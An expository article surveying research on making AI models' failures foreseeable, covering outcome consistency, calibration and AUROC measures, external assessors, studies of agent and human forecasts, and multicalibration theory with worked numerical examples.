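# Training AI models so that others can foresee their failures, and what it costs in capability

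## What it means to foresee a model's failures, and how it is measured

Developers usually judge an AI model by its accuracy, the share of tasks on which it succeeds. Accuracy measures how often a model fails but not on which tasks, and a person deciding whether to rely on a particular answer needs to know whether that answer is likely to be wrong. A failure is foreseeable if an observer gave it a high probability before relying on the output. The observer may be a user, an overseer, a weaker model or a statistical forecaster. In recent years researchers have tried to train models directly to make their failures foreseeable. Some methods let a model abstain or pass a case to someone else, and some reward honest statements of confidence. Others train models to behave consistently, to give answers that a weaker checker can verify, or to make their rare failures predictable from a small test.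 Whether these methods reduce capability depends on what "foresee" and "capability" mean.

### Two models that succeed 60% of the time

An erratic model and a steady model can both succeed 60% of the time. The erratic model has a 60% chance of success on every task, independently on each run. The steady model always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. A benchmark that runs each task once gives both about the same score. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw the same contrast for agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with software tools, and judge the steady kind far easier to manage. Their example of erratic behaviour is an airline's customer service agent that, given the same request and policy, approves a refund on only three attempts out of five.

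Suppose an observer ranks tasks by how likely the erratic model is to fail. Each outcome is a random draw with a 60% chance of success, so studying the wording, subject, length or full record of earlier runs doesn't help the observer predict which tasks the model will fail. The observer will rank a randomly chosen failure as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen success only half the time, the same as guessing, and better data or more computing power would not improve this. With the steady model, success is a fixed property of the task, so an observer who had worked out the pattern could name every failure in advance.

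Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with outcome consistency. They run each task several times, compute the success rate p on it, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². The erratic model has p = 0.6 on every task, so it scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. The steady model has p = 1 or p = 0 on each task, so it scores 1.

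Two properties of this measure matter when someone reports that training has improved it. First, the score comes out too high when each task is run only a few times. With five runs per task, the number Rabanser and colleagues used, the erratic model would score about 0.23 on average, because its results on some tasks would look more consistent by chance than they are. Second, the score depends on accuracy. A model that succeeds 95% of the time cannot score below 0.81, however its failures are distributed across tasks, so a higher consistency score may reflect only higher accuracy.

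Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into bias, which repeats on every run, and variance, which changes from run to run, and report the share due to variance. With squared error, the erratic model's error of 0.4 consists of 0.16 of bias and 0.24 of variance, a share of 60%. For the steady model the share is zero. In the frontier models they tested, the share rose as the models reasoned for longer. They associate repeated error with a model that pursues the wrong goal, and variable error with something closer to an industrial accident. A steady failure is therefore easier to foresee but may be no less harmful.

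### Foresight depends on the observer

Observers can foresee a model's failures before a run only if it behaves consistently, because they can't know the result of a random draw in advance. They also have to find the pattern in the failures. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a framework for studying such forecasts, describes six hypothetical self-driving cars with the same expected performance, 62.5%, on roads that differ in how winding and foggy they are. One car's failures depend only on the bends, so an observer can predict them with a simple function of that one variable. Another's depend only on the fog. Predicting the failures of two more cars requires both variables, and the last two show no pattern that functions this simple can capture.

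The framework therefore defines unpredictability as the lowest average penalty that any predictor in a given set can reach, where the predictors have limited data, computing power or parameters. This means a program may be able to predict a model's failures when a user can't. For example, if a model fails whenever the character codes of the prompt add up to a multiple of five, a program that knows the rule foresees every failure, but a human reader foresees none. The model's outcome consistency is perfect because the same wording always gives the same result, although rewording the question could change the result.

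The observer has to foresee the outcome. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* does not require a forecast of every action, because people often use AI to get outputs they could not have produced themselves. Someone who requests a marketing speech wants to know in advance whether it will follow the outline and avoid offence, and would gain little from a model whose every word they could guess. Simple behaviour does not guarantee foreseeable outcomes. If a classifier gives every input the same label, it is easy to predict the label, but an observer who wants to know where the classifier errs must solve the original classification problem. Because a model that always fails is fully predictable, the framework aims for both predictability and performance.

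### Three moments at which a failure can come to light

The earliest moment to foresee a failure is before the model starts to answer, when the observer has the task, the record of past results and sometimes the model's internal state. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict success after the model had taken in the question and before it had produced a word. The probes' forecasts weakened as one model reasoned for longer and became more accurate. Training for consistency helps at this stage by removing randomness, and training for accurate self-description helps by letting an observer learn beforehand how the model will behave. Losses that make rare failures easier to forecast also help, though they concern the rate of failure over a whole deployment, not which cases will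 fail. A system that hands cases to a person or another model can also do so at this stage, if the input alone decides who answers.

The second opportunity to foresee a failure comes when the model responds, by stating its confidence in an answer or declining to give one. Abstention losses and rewards for honest confidence are meant to improve this signal. The observer has to run the model to get the signal, and with agents it may arrive too late. Rabanser and colleagues asked their agents to rate their confidence after completing a task, when an agent may already have paid out a refund.

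The last moment is when the observer checks the answer. Foreseeing failures then depends on legibility, which is how easily an observer weaker than the model can check its answer and reasoning. Prover-verifier games, in which one model writes solutions and a weaker one judges them, train for legibility. By this point the erratic model has produced its answer, and if it writes computer programs, a test may expose each bad one at once. So failures that nobody could rank before the run can all be foreseeable before anyone relies on the output. Evidence that training has helped at one moment is therefore weak evidence that it has helped at the others.

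### Measuring foresight

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. An observer can read it from the model's outputs, such as the probabilities of the words it produced, or the model can state it in words. Four measures recur in the literature, and all apply equally to forecasts by someone other than the model.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as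 half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. Coverage is the share of inputs that a model answers instead of abstaining.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table compares three sets of confidences for the same ten answers. The constant set gives every answer 0.6. The graded set gives 0.8 to five answers, four of which are right, and 0.4 to the other five, two of which are right. The inflated set adds 0.2 to each confidence in the graded set.

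| | Constant | Graded | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the five answers with four right | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Confidence on the five answers with two right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Expected accuracy at 50% coverage | 60% | 80% | 80% |

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In the graded set, the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10 and the lower confidence in 2. Counting ties as half, this gives an AUROC of (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. Inflation doesn't change the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same, but every stated confidence is now 0.2 too high. The constant set has no calibration error, but it doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. A user with time to check half the answers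 might as well pick them at random. The constant and inflated sets both have a Brier score of 0.24, so the Brier score alone doesn't show which fault is present.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, also use a constant confidence of 0.6 to separate the two ideas, and they estimate how many correct answers are lost when discrimination is weak. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. The model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and became negligible only at 0.95 or above. The exact figures depend on the simulated distribution, but they show that a model with a respectable-looking AUROC can still have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors.

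Researchers disagree about which measure to trust. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) holds that ranking answers by confidence is less useful in deployment than having confidence scores that match accuracy, but notes that measuring calibration error requires marking each free-form answer as simply right or wrong. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, which measures ranking, because the confidence that models state in words is often on the wrong scale. Yona and colleagues would replace both measures with a curve showing how many correct answers are kept at each allowed level of error. The choice depends largely on how the scores will be used. A team that automatically blocks software changes when a reviewing model reports more than 85% confidence needs that figure to be accurate, while a team with time to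 review half of all cases only needs the cases ranked in the right order.

AUROC also doesn't measure when a warning comes. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied responses that fall into endless repetition. A rule that fires only when a response reaches its length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, although by then the loop had filled the rest of the response. In one model, probes at every layer compared had an AUROC above 0.96, but the share of tokens (word fragments) they flagged in the 256 before the loop varied sevenfold between layers. De Negri and colleagues instead fix the rate of false alarms in advance and score each alarm by whether it comes before the failure begins.

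The Brier score is suitable for training because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest probabilities receive the lowest penalty on average. If the true chance of success is p and an observer states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when q = p. The second term does not depend on q, so no forecast made before the run can reduce it. Its average over tasks, (1 − outcome consistency)/4, is therefore a floor on the expected score. For the erratic model this floor is 0.24, which a constant forecast of 0.6 already reaches. The same forecast also scores 0.24 for the steady model, but there the floor is zero, so better forecasts could remove the whole penalty.

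Comparing Brier scores between models also requires care because, as Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) point out in *PredictaBoard*, the score's scale depends on the proportion of successes. An observer who always predicts a model's average accuracy scores 0.24 when that accuracy is 60% and about 0.05 when it is 95%. Training that makes a model more accurate can therefore make it appear more predictable, even if no one has become better at telling which answers are wrong.

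### Assessors

An assessor is a separate model that predicts, case by case, whether another model will succeed. *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) introduced the idea and proposed that every deployed AI system should have its own assessor. To build one, a developer runs the subject model on many test tasks, records the results and trains the assessor to turn features of a task into a probability of success. The features may be the raw text, a numerical summary of it, or ratings of the task's mental demands.

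Unlike a verifier, which inspects the answer, an assessor works before the model runs. Pacchiardi and colleagues bar assessors in their benchmark from using the subject model's outputs, partly to avoid paying for runs that will fail and partly so that the model cannot sway its assessor with persuasive text, but they allow access to its internal activations. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) add in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* that outside auditors can build an assessor, and that a perfect one would err only where the outcome is truly random.

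A model's own confidence sometimes predicts its failures better than an external assessor does. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a test on data-formatting tasks with versions of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. For the largest version, the model's own estimates had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.125 for a small external assessor (lower is better). But the assessor could make its predictions without running the model. Rejecting the tasks to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The paper also warns that asking a model to forecast its own success creates competing goals in training, so its performance may suffer as its estimates improve.

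Adding an assessor does not change the subject model, so it does not reduce the model's capability. But it also cannot make the model less random or simplify a complicated pattern of failures. Those improvements require changing the model itself, which may reduce its capability.

### What "without lowering capability" can mean

A report can easily mislead readers about how much capability a model loses, even if its figures are accurate. Suppose the model uses its graded confidence and answers only the five questions in the table rated 0.8. Its accuracy on the questions it attempts rises from 60% to 80%, but the share of all ten questions that it answers correctly falls from 60% to 40%. If it had to answer all ten, it would still get 60% right.

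The last of these is full-coverage accuracy, which is a model's accuracy when it may not abstain. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this term. Full-coverage accuracy is the clearest test of whether training has damaged a model's skill rather than made it abstain more often. It also limits how accurate the model can be at each level of coverage.

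Capability can also mean average loss, the mean of whatever penalty the developer has chosen. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention. Answering all ten questions gives an average loss of 0.4, and answering only the better five gives 0.1 + 0.5c. Abstaining gives the lower loss only when c is below 0.6, so whether the cautious model counts as better depends on the developer's choice of c. If the penalty includes the Brier score, the loss can fall even if no answer changes, because the graded confidences score 0.20 and the constant ones score 0.24.

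A third meaning is the range of tasks that a model attempts and can sometimes solve. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* mentions a proposal to penalise errors on easy tasks more heavily than errors on hard ones, so that failures fall where people expect them. A model could respond by solving more easy problems and fewer hard ones, which would change this range but could leave average accuracy the same. Rabanser and colleagues raise a similar worry that training for consistency may conflict with the exploration through which a model finds new strategies.

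Turning the erratic 60% model into the steady one would make every failure foreseeable in principle, without changing full-coverage accuracy or the average error rate. But it would reduce what the model can achieve with repeated attempts. The erratic model can solve any of the tasks, so with five independent attempts at each and a reliable way to recognise a correct result, it would succeed on about 99% of them, while the steady model would remain at 60% however often it tried.

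## How well people and programs foresee the failures of current models

Failures have become only partly easier to foresee as models have become more capable. If capability alone made failures easy to foresee, developers would have little reason to train for this. Newer models report their average chance of success more accurately than older ones did, but on open-ended tasks they are no better at recognising which of their attempts failed. Programs that predict a model's failures from outside do well on familiar kinds of task and worse on new ones, especially with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People have tended to trust capable models with questions the models can't answer reliably.

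### What agents report about their own results

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents on two benchmarks. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, and the team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. They used twelve metrics to measure consistency, robustness, safety and predictability, and judged predictability from the agents' own confidence ratings.

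Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in the Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents on τ-bench can get clues about whether they have succeeded from the simulated customers' replies, while the open web offers no such feedback. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

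Princeton's public leaderboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists agents with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, but its AUROC is 0.54, hardly better than guessing. An agent that succeeds on only 28% has the same AUROC.

The top agent's confidence had a Brier score (average squared error) of 0.19. A user who ignored it and assumed an 80% chance of success every time would have had a better score of 0.16. By this measure, only three of the fifteen agents beat a constant forecast set at their own accuracy.

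Yet most of the top agent's failures followed a pattern that its own confidence did not reflect. The agent tended to get the same result each time it repeated a task, with an outcome consistency of 0.85, or about 0.81 after correcting for only five runs per task. A forecaster who knew its success rate on every task could therefore have reduced the squared error to about 0.05.

Some of the progress in calibration may be a by-product of higher accuracy. An agent that reported 85% confidence after every task would have a calibration error of 0.68 if it succeeded 17% of the time, but only 0.05 if it succeeded 80% of the time. On the leaderboard, the least accurate agents are among the worst calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have trained for calibration, but cannot confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private. Faulty benchmarks also distort the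 measure, since an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing the flawed τ-bench tasks improved predictability more than it improved any other aspect of reliability.

Accuracy also affects the consistency scores. The least accurate agent, which succeeded 17% of the time, scored 0.80, while an agent that succeeded about half the time had the lowest score, 0.55.

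The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered models released up to January. The Princeton team has since added newer models and found the same trend. Accuracy jumped, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The team also corrected its consistency formula, which had scored every task with mixed results as zero, and blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including online copies of the benchmark. The study still uses only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each. Rewording a request also lowered some models' accuracy, particularly on GAIA, so an observer who has learned where an agent fails under one wording can't assume it will fail in the same places under another.

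### Errors in long answers

A single confidence rating helps little with a long answer, which may contain dozens of claims. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that larger models are less reliable in long answers because their mistakes compound faster and leave fewer signs. In the study, open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters wrote long factual answers with reasoning mode off, and a verifier built on Claude marked each claim as supported or unsupported. The main measure, degradation, is the rise in the rate of unsupported claims from the start of an answer to the end, divided by the rate at the start. Chakrabarti reports that degradation grows up to 39-fold with model size.

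Much of this growth comes from dividing by the initial error rate. Larger models start with a lower rate, so the same rise in percentage points counts as greater degradation. The table shows results for the Qwen3 family on one set of open-domain prompts. The last two columns are approximate and were calculated from the first two by multiplication.

| Parameters | Unsupported at start | Degradation | Rise in percentage points | Unsupported at end |
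|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 9 | 72% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 23 | 49% |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 15 | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 17 | 28% |

The largest model makes fewer unsupported claims at the end of its answers than the smallest makes at the start. The regression behind the measure also gives a slope that does not depend on the division. On these prompts, the slope rises from 0.40 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.00 at 4 billion parameters, then varies between 0.81 and 1.14 with no steady trend. Chakrabarti points out that almost all the slopes are statistically significant. This shows that errors become more common as an answer goes on, but not that the increase keeps getting steeper in larger models.

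The evidence for compounding has a similar weakness. After an unsupported claim, the next claim was also unsupported 95% of the time in the smallest Qwen3 model and 65% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model. After a supported claim, the rate fell from 74% to 23%. Both rates fell, and only the ratio between them rose, from 1.28 to 2.85. Some of the clustering comes from topics that a model knows little about. When Chakrabarti kept only the answers that contained both kinds of claim, the ratio was smaller, rising from 1.08 to 1.71. A higher ratio helps an observer who can check a few claims, because one error is then a stronger warning about the next claim.

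The argument that these errors are less visible relies on semantic entropy, a detector that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Readings were 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. But Chakrabarti reports readings only for unsupported claims, which doesn't show whether the detector can separate them from supported ones, as it must to be useful. The difference in readings was also about the same at every model size, and the less visible errors made up a smaller share in larger models, falling from 86% in the smallest to 69% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

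A further experiment by Chakrabarti gives stronger evidence about the cause. After a smaller model made its first error, a larger model adjusted the smaller one's word choices, which removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims that would have followed. Many later errors therefore seem to depend on how the model continues after a mistake. But the adjustment uses the larger model's probabilities at every step where it acts, so some of the benefit may come from the larger model's greater knowledge.

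### Forecasts by programs

Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, which are programs that predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. The assessors converted the text of a question into numbers and learned from the model's past results on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 11,000 exam questions. Most of the 492 pairs performed close to chance (an AUROC of 0.5), and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7.

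PredictaBoard scores each model together with its assessor, because if assessors were scored alone, one could win by being paired with a model that always fails. The assessor rejects the riskiest questions until the model's accuracy on the rest reaches a target, and the pair's score is the share of questions left. In one illustration, a model with 50% accuracy beats one with 66% because its assessor predicts much better which questions the model will get right.

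With a target of 80% accuracy, the best real pairs kept a good share of the questions, partly because the best model was already right 75% of the time. At 90% the share fell sharply, and above 95% it was close to zero for every pair. Scores were also lower on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that the assessors had not seen in training, and different pairs scored highest. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest several ways to improve the results, including training models that are "intrinsically more predictable".

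The weak results could be due to the assessors or to the models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, gave assessors better information. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales of difficulty, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences. A 19th rating covered how hard the answer was to guess. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, used the 19 ratings to predict whether each of 15 models would succeed.

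For comparison, the team trained one assessor on word embeddings, which represent the meaning of words as numbers. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict success from the text of the question. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate models.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
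| Fine-tuned Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the difficulty ratings did no better than the fine-tuned Llama model, though the random forest took four seconds to train on a laptop and the Llama model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. On new material, the ratings did better. They were also well calibrated, with an average error of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

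Even the embeddings reached 0.81 on familiar tasks, well above the best results in PredictaBoard, which used similar methods, probably because the questions were more varied. Easy questions are simpler to tell from hard ones when they come from 20 benchmarks than when they come from a single exam. The embeddings fell to chance on new benchmarks, which suggests that they had mostly learned to recognise where a question came from. An assessor with an AUROC of 0.84 across such a mixture therefore might not do as well on the narrower range of tasks in a particular workplace.

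Greater capability alone did not make models harder to predict. On familiar tasks, the AUROC of the ratings-based assessor rose from 0.79 for Babbage-002, a weak early model from OpenAI, to 0.88 for GPT-4o. Reasoning models were the exception. On new benchmarks, the assessor's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the range of training questions and to too few questions hard enough for the strongest models. But the lack of hard questions cannot be the whole explanation, because the assessor did not predict equally accurate models equally well. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and the largest Llama model had nearly the same accuracy, 70% and 68%, yet on new benchmarks the assessor's AUROC was 0.69 for the DeepSeek model and 0.82 for the Llama model. Longer reasoning also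 weakened the forecasts that Lugoloobi and colleagues drew from a model's internal activations.

### Forecasts by people

Most users have no assessor, so they try a model on a few questions and judge from the answers what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how this can make a better model perform worse in use. Suppose one model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. A second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people usually learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who has seen it solve advanced problems may give it all their mathematics, including single-variable calculus, and so see more errors than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic.

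Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 responses covering 79 tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the team increasingly selected pairs that were likely to change them. The revisions followed regular patterns. BERT, a small language model from 2018, could predict from the text whether a person would change their mind better than larger models could.

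Vafa and colleagues then compared these beliefs with what real models could do. When mistakes mattered little, larger models did better on the questions people would give them. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because people became overconfident in them after a short interaction. Participants saw only one answer before revising each belief, so the result applies to first impressions more than to long experience with a model.

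A *Nature* paper from the same year, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, traced part of the problem to the models' errors. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model that succeeds on hard questions may still fail easy ones in the same field, and that people's predictions become less reliable as models become more capable.

Both studies date from when GPT-4 was a leading model. More recent tests show that difficulty does predict failure on average. All the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, including those from 2026, were less accurate on GAIA's hardest level than on its easiest. But a user cannot tell from an average trend which easy task will go wrong. These tests did not ask people for forecasts, so they don't show whether users now foresee failures better than they did in 2024.

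One possible remedy is to teach users where a model tends to fail. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-3.5, but the lesson did not improve people's accuracy when they answered exam questions with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They first looked for topics on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time, to see whether there was anything to teach.

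On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. Both counts leave out a topic with zero accuracy. The rest of GPT-4o's errors were spread over topics that it usually handled well. By this measure, GPT-4o made fewer errors, but simple rules that a person can remember caught a smaller share of them.

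Stringham and colleagues tested several methods of automatically describing a model's weak topics. Another language model rated how well each description matched the known topics, from 1 to 5. The method from the 2023 study did not average above 3.25 in any test. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often scored close to 4, but the results varied widely between models and subjects. Poor descriptions may therefore explain part of the earlier failure.

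The choice of measure may explain more of it. A user who correctly decides not to trust a model may still not know the answer, and then their accuracy does not improve. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, before and after a lesson on its strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen became better at anticipating its failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

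The benefit was uneven. People's accuracy in anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. In the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that did not fit the question. The study had no comparison group that went without the lessons, and participants saw the same questions both times. Most of them were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. The lessons described GPT-3.5, so users would need new ones whenever a developer replaced the model with a version that failed on different kinds of questions.

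## Whether predictable errors have to cost accuracy

Anyone who can describe a model's weakness well enough to teach it to users could also report it to the developer, who could correct the model instead. On this view, a visible pattern in a model's failures is a sign of unfinished training, and removing it should make the model more accurate. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, prove a version of this for models that give the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. An outside observer can forecast such a model's losses better than the model's own probabilities do if and only if the model violates multicalibration, which is calibration within every subgroup that a given class of tests can pick out. A developer who finds a violation can use it to reduce the model's loss. The theorem has exceptions, though, and some researchers argue that a slightly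 less accurate model can serve its users better if they know when to rely on it.

### When an observer can beat a model's own estimate

Let p be the probability that the model gives to "yes", and let y be 1 if "yes" is right and 0 otherwise. The squared loss on one case, or its Brier score, is (y − p)², which averages p(1 − p) if p is the true probability. Gollakota and colleagues call this average the self-entropy estimate. Every probability a model states therefore implies a forecast of the model's own loss, and anyone can calculate that forecast from p alone.

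Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 on every input. Half the inputs are short and half are long, and "yes" is right on 90% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones. Since "yes" is right 60% of the time overall, the model is perfectly calibrated, and its self-entropy estimate is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on every input. The loss is 0.16 when "yes" is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, so it averages 0.18 on short inputs and 0.30 on long ones, and an observer who notices the effect of length can predict both averages.

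This advantage follows from the identity (y − p)² = p(1 − p) + (y − p)(1 − 2p), where the left side is the squared loss and p(1 − p) is the model's estimate of it. If "yes" is right at a rate q within some group, the average loss in that group differs from the model's estimate by (q − p)(1 − 2p). For short inputs this is 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.06, and for long inputs it is +0.06. An observer can improve on the model's estimate only by finding a group where q differs from p, and any such group is a violation of multicalibration.

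The factor (1 − 2p) also creates a blind spot at p = 1/2, where it equals zero. A model that always gives 0.5 has a squared loss of 0.25 whatever happens, so nobody can forecast its loss better than it does. Its accuracy could still be improved. If "yes" is right on 90% of short inputs and 10% of long ones, for example, a correction by length would raise accuracy from 50% to 90%. Errors in probabilities near 1/2 also have little effect on the loss. When p is 0.4 or 0.6, an error of 0.3 shifts the expected loss by only 0.06. Gollakota and colleagues suggest checking a model with several proper scoring rules whose blind spots lie at different probabilities.

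How much an observer can foresee depends on what they can see, and the theorem has a version for each level of access. An observer who sees only the stated probability can beat the model's estimate only if the model is miscalibrated in the ordinary sense. In the example, this observer sees 0.6 every time and can do no better than 0.24. An observer who also sees the input can exploit any violation of multicalibration, such as the one by length. Observers with the most access also see a representation of the input, either internal, such as the activations that Lugoloobi and colleagues probed, or external, such as another model's analysis or a doctor's notes. With enough computing power, an observer could reconstruct an internal representation from the input, but could not recover a doctor's notes from an X-ray.

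Gollakota and colleagues define an observer's advantage as the drop in squared error when the observer's forecasts of the loss replace the self-entropy estimate. They build each test of multicalibration by multiplying the gap between an observer's forecast and that estimate by (1 − 2p). Under the theorem, the largest violation on these tests is at least half the best advantage, and at most the square root of the best advantage in a slightly larger class of observers. In the example, the advantage is 0.06², or 0.0036. The violation is also 0.0036, which lies between the bounds of 0.0018 and 0.06. The bounds are too wide to be of much use for estimating one quantity from the other, but they show that there can be no advantage without a violation.

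Most users care more about whether an answer is right than about squared loss. Gollakota and colleagues extend the result to classifiers that output only a label, provided that no blanket swap, such as replacing every "cat" with "dog", would reduce the classifier's loss. Rabanser and Papernot apply it to right-or-wrong errors in selective classification, where a model can abstain. They conclude that how well a model can forecast its own mistakes tightly limits how close it can come to abstaining on the right cases.

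### Correcting the errors that an observer can see

A developer who knows that length matters can also improve the model by replacing its stated probability with the measured rate in each group, so that "yes" gets 0.9 on short inputs and 0.3 on long ones. The average loss falls from 0.24 to 0.15. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, because the model now answers "no" on long inputs.

Correcting the model's probabilities by length doesn't always change its accuracy. Suppose "yes" is right on 50% of long inputs instead of 30%, and the model gives it a probability of 0.7 everywhere, which is again calibrated overall. The correction lowers the loss from 0.21 to 0.17, but accuracy stays at 70% because "no" is never the better answer and the model keeps answering "yes". The table also gives the AUROC in each case for the model's own confidence in its answers and for an observer who knows how often the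 model fails at each length.

| | "Yes" right on 30% of long inputs: before | After | "Yes" right on 50% of long inputs: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes", short inputs | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Probability of "yes", long inputs | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average squared loss | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| AUROC of the model's confidence | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
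| AUROC of the observer | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

When "yes" is right on 30% of long inputs, the correction halves the number of failures but makes the remaining ones harder to foresee. The observer's AUROC drops from 0.81 to 0.66 because the correction removes the failures that were easiest to predict. A developer who looked only at AUROC would think the correction had done harm. When "yes" is right on 50% of long inputs, the correction removes no failures, but the model's confidence now reflects everything the observer knew.

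With enough data to measure each group's true rate, this kind of correction cannot lower accuracy. If the model assigns one probability to a whole group, it also gives the whole group one answer. The correction either keeps that answer or switches to one that is right more often. Accuracy rises only if the corrected probability crosses 1/2. The squared loss falls in both cases, by the group's share of the inputs times the square of the correction. In the first example, each group contributes 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045, for a total drop of 0.09.

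So a developer doesn't have to choose between accuracy and error patterns that the developer could detect. The developer can use such a pattern to improve the answers, the stated confidence or both. After that, an observer with the same tests can't use them to learn more than the model's confidence already shows. Gollakota and colleagues draw the same conclusion for networks with two outputs, one for the answer and one that forecasts the loss. If the loss forecast is much better than the self-entropy estimate at the end of training, the answers could have been better. The extra output may still be useful during training, because it can reveal where multicalibration fails.

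Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained six types of model on two sets of banking records, then trained four types of program to forecast each model's losses. The forecasters had the largest advantage over models that were badly calibrated within subgroups defined by features such as occupation and education. The forecasters had almost no advantage over logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, which were well calibrated. The tasks were small yes-or-no problems with a few dozen columns of data, where ordinary training can find most of the patterns that an outside program could.

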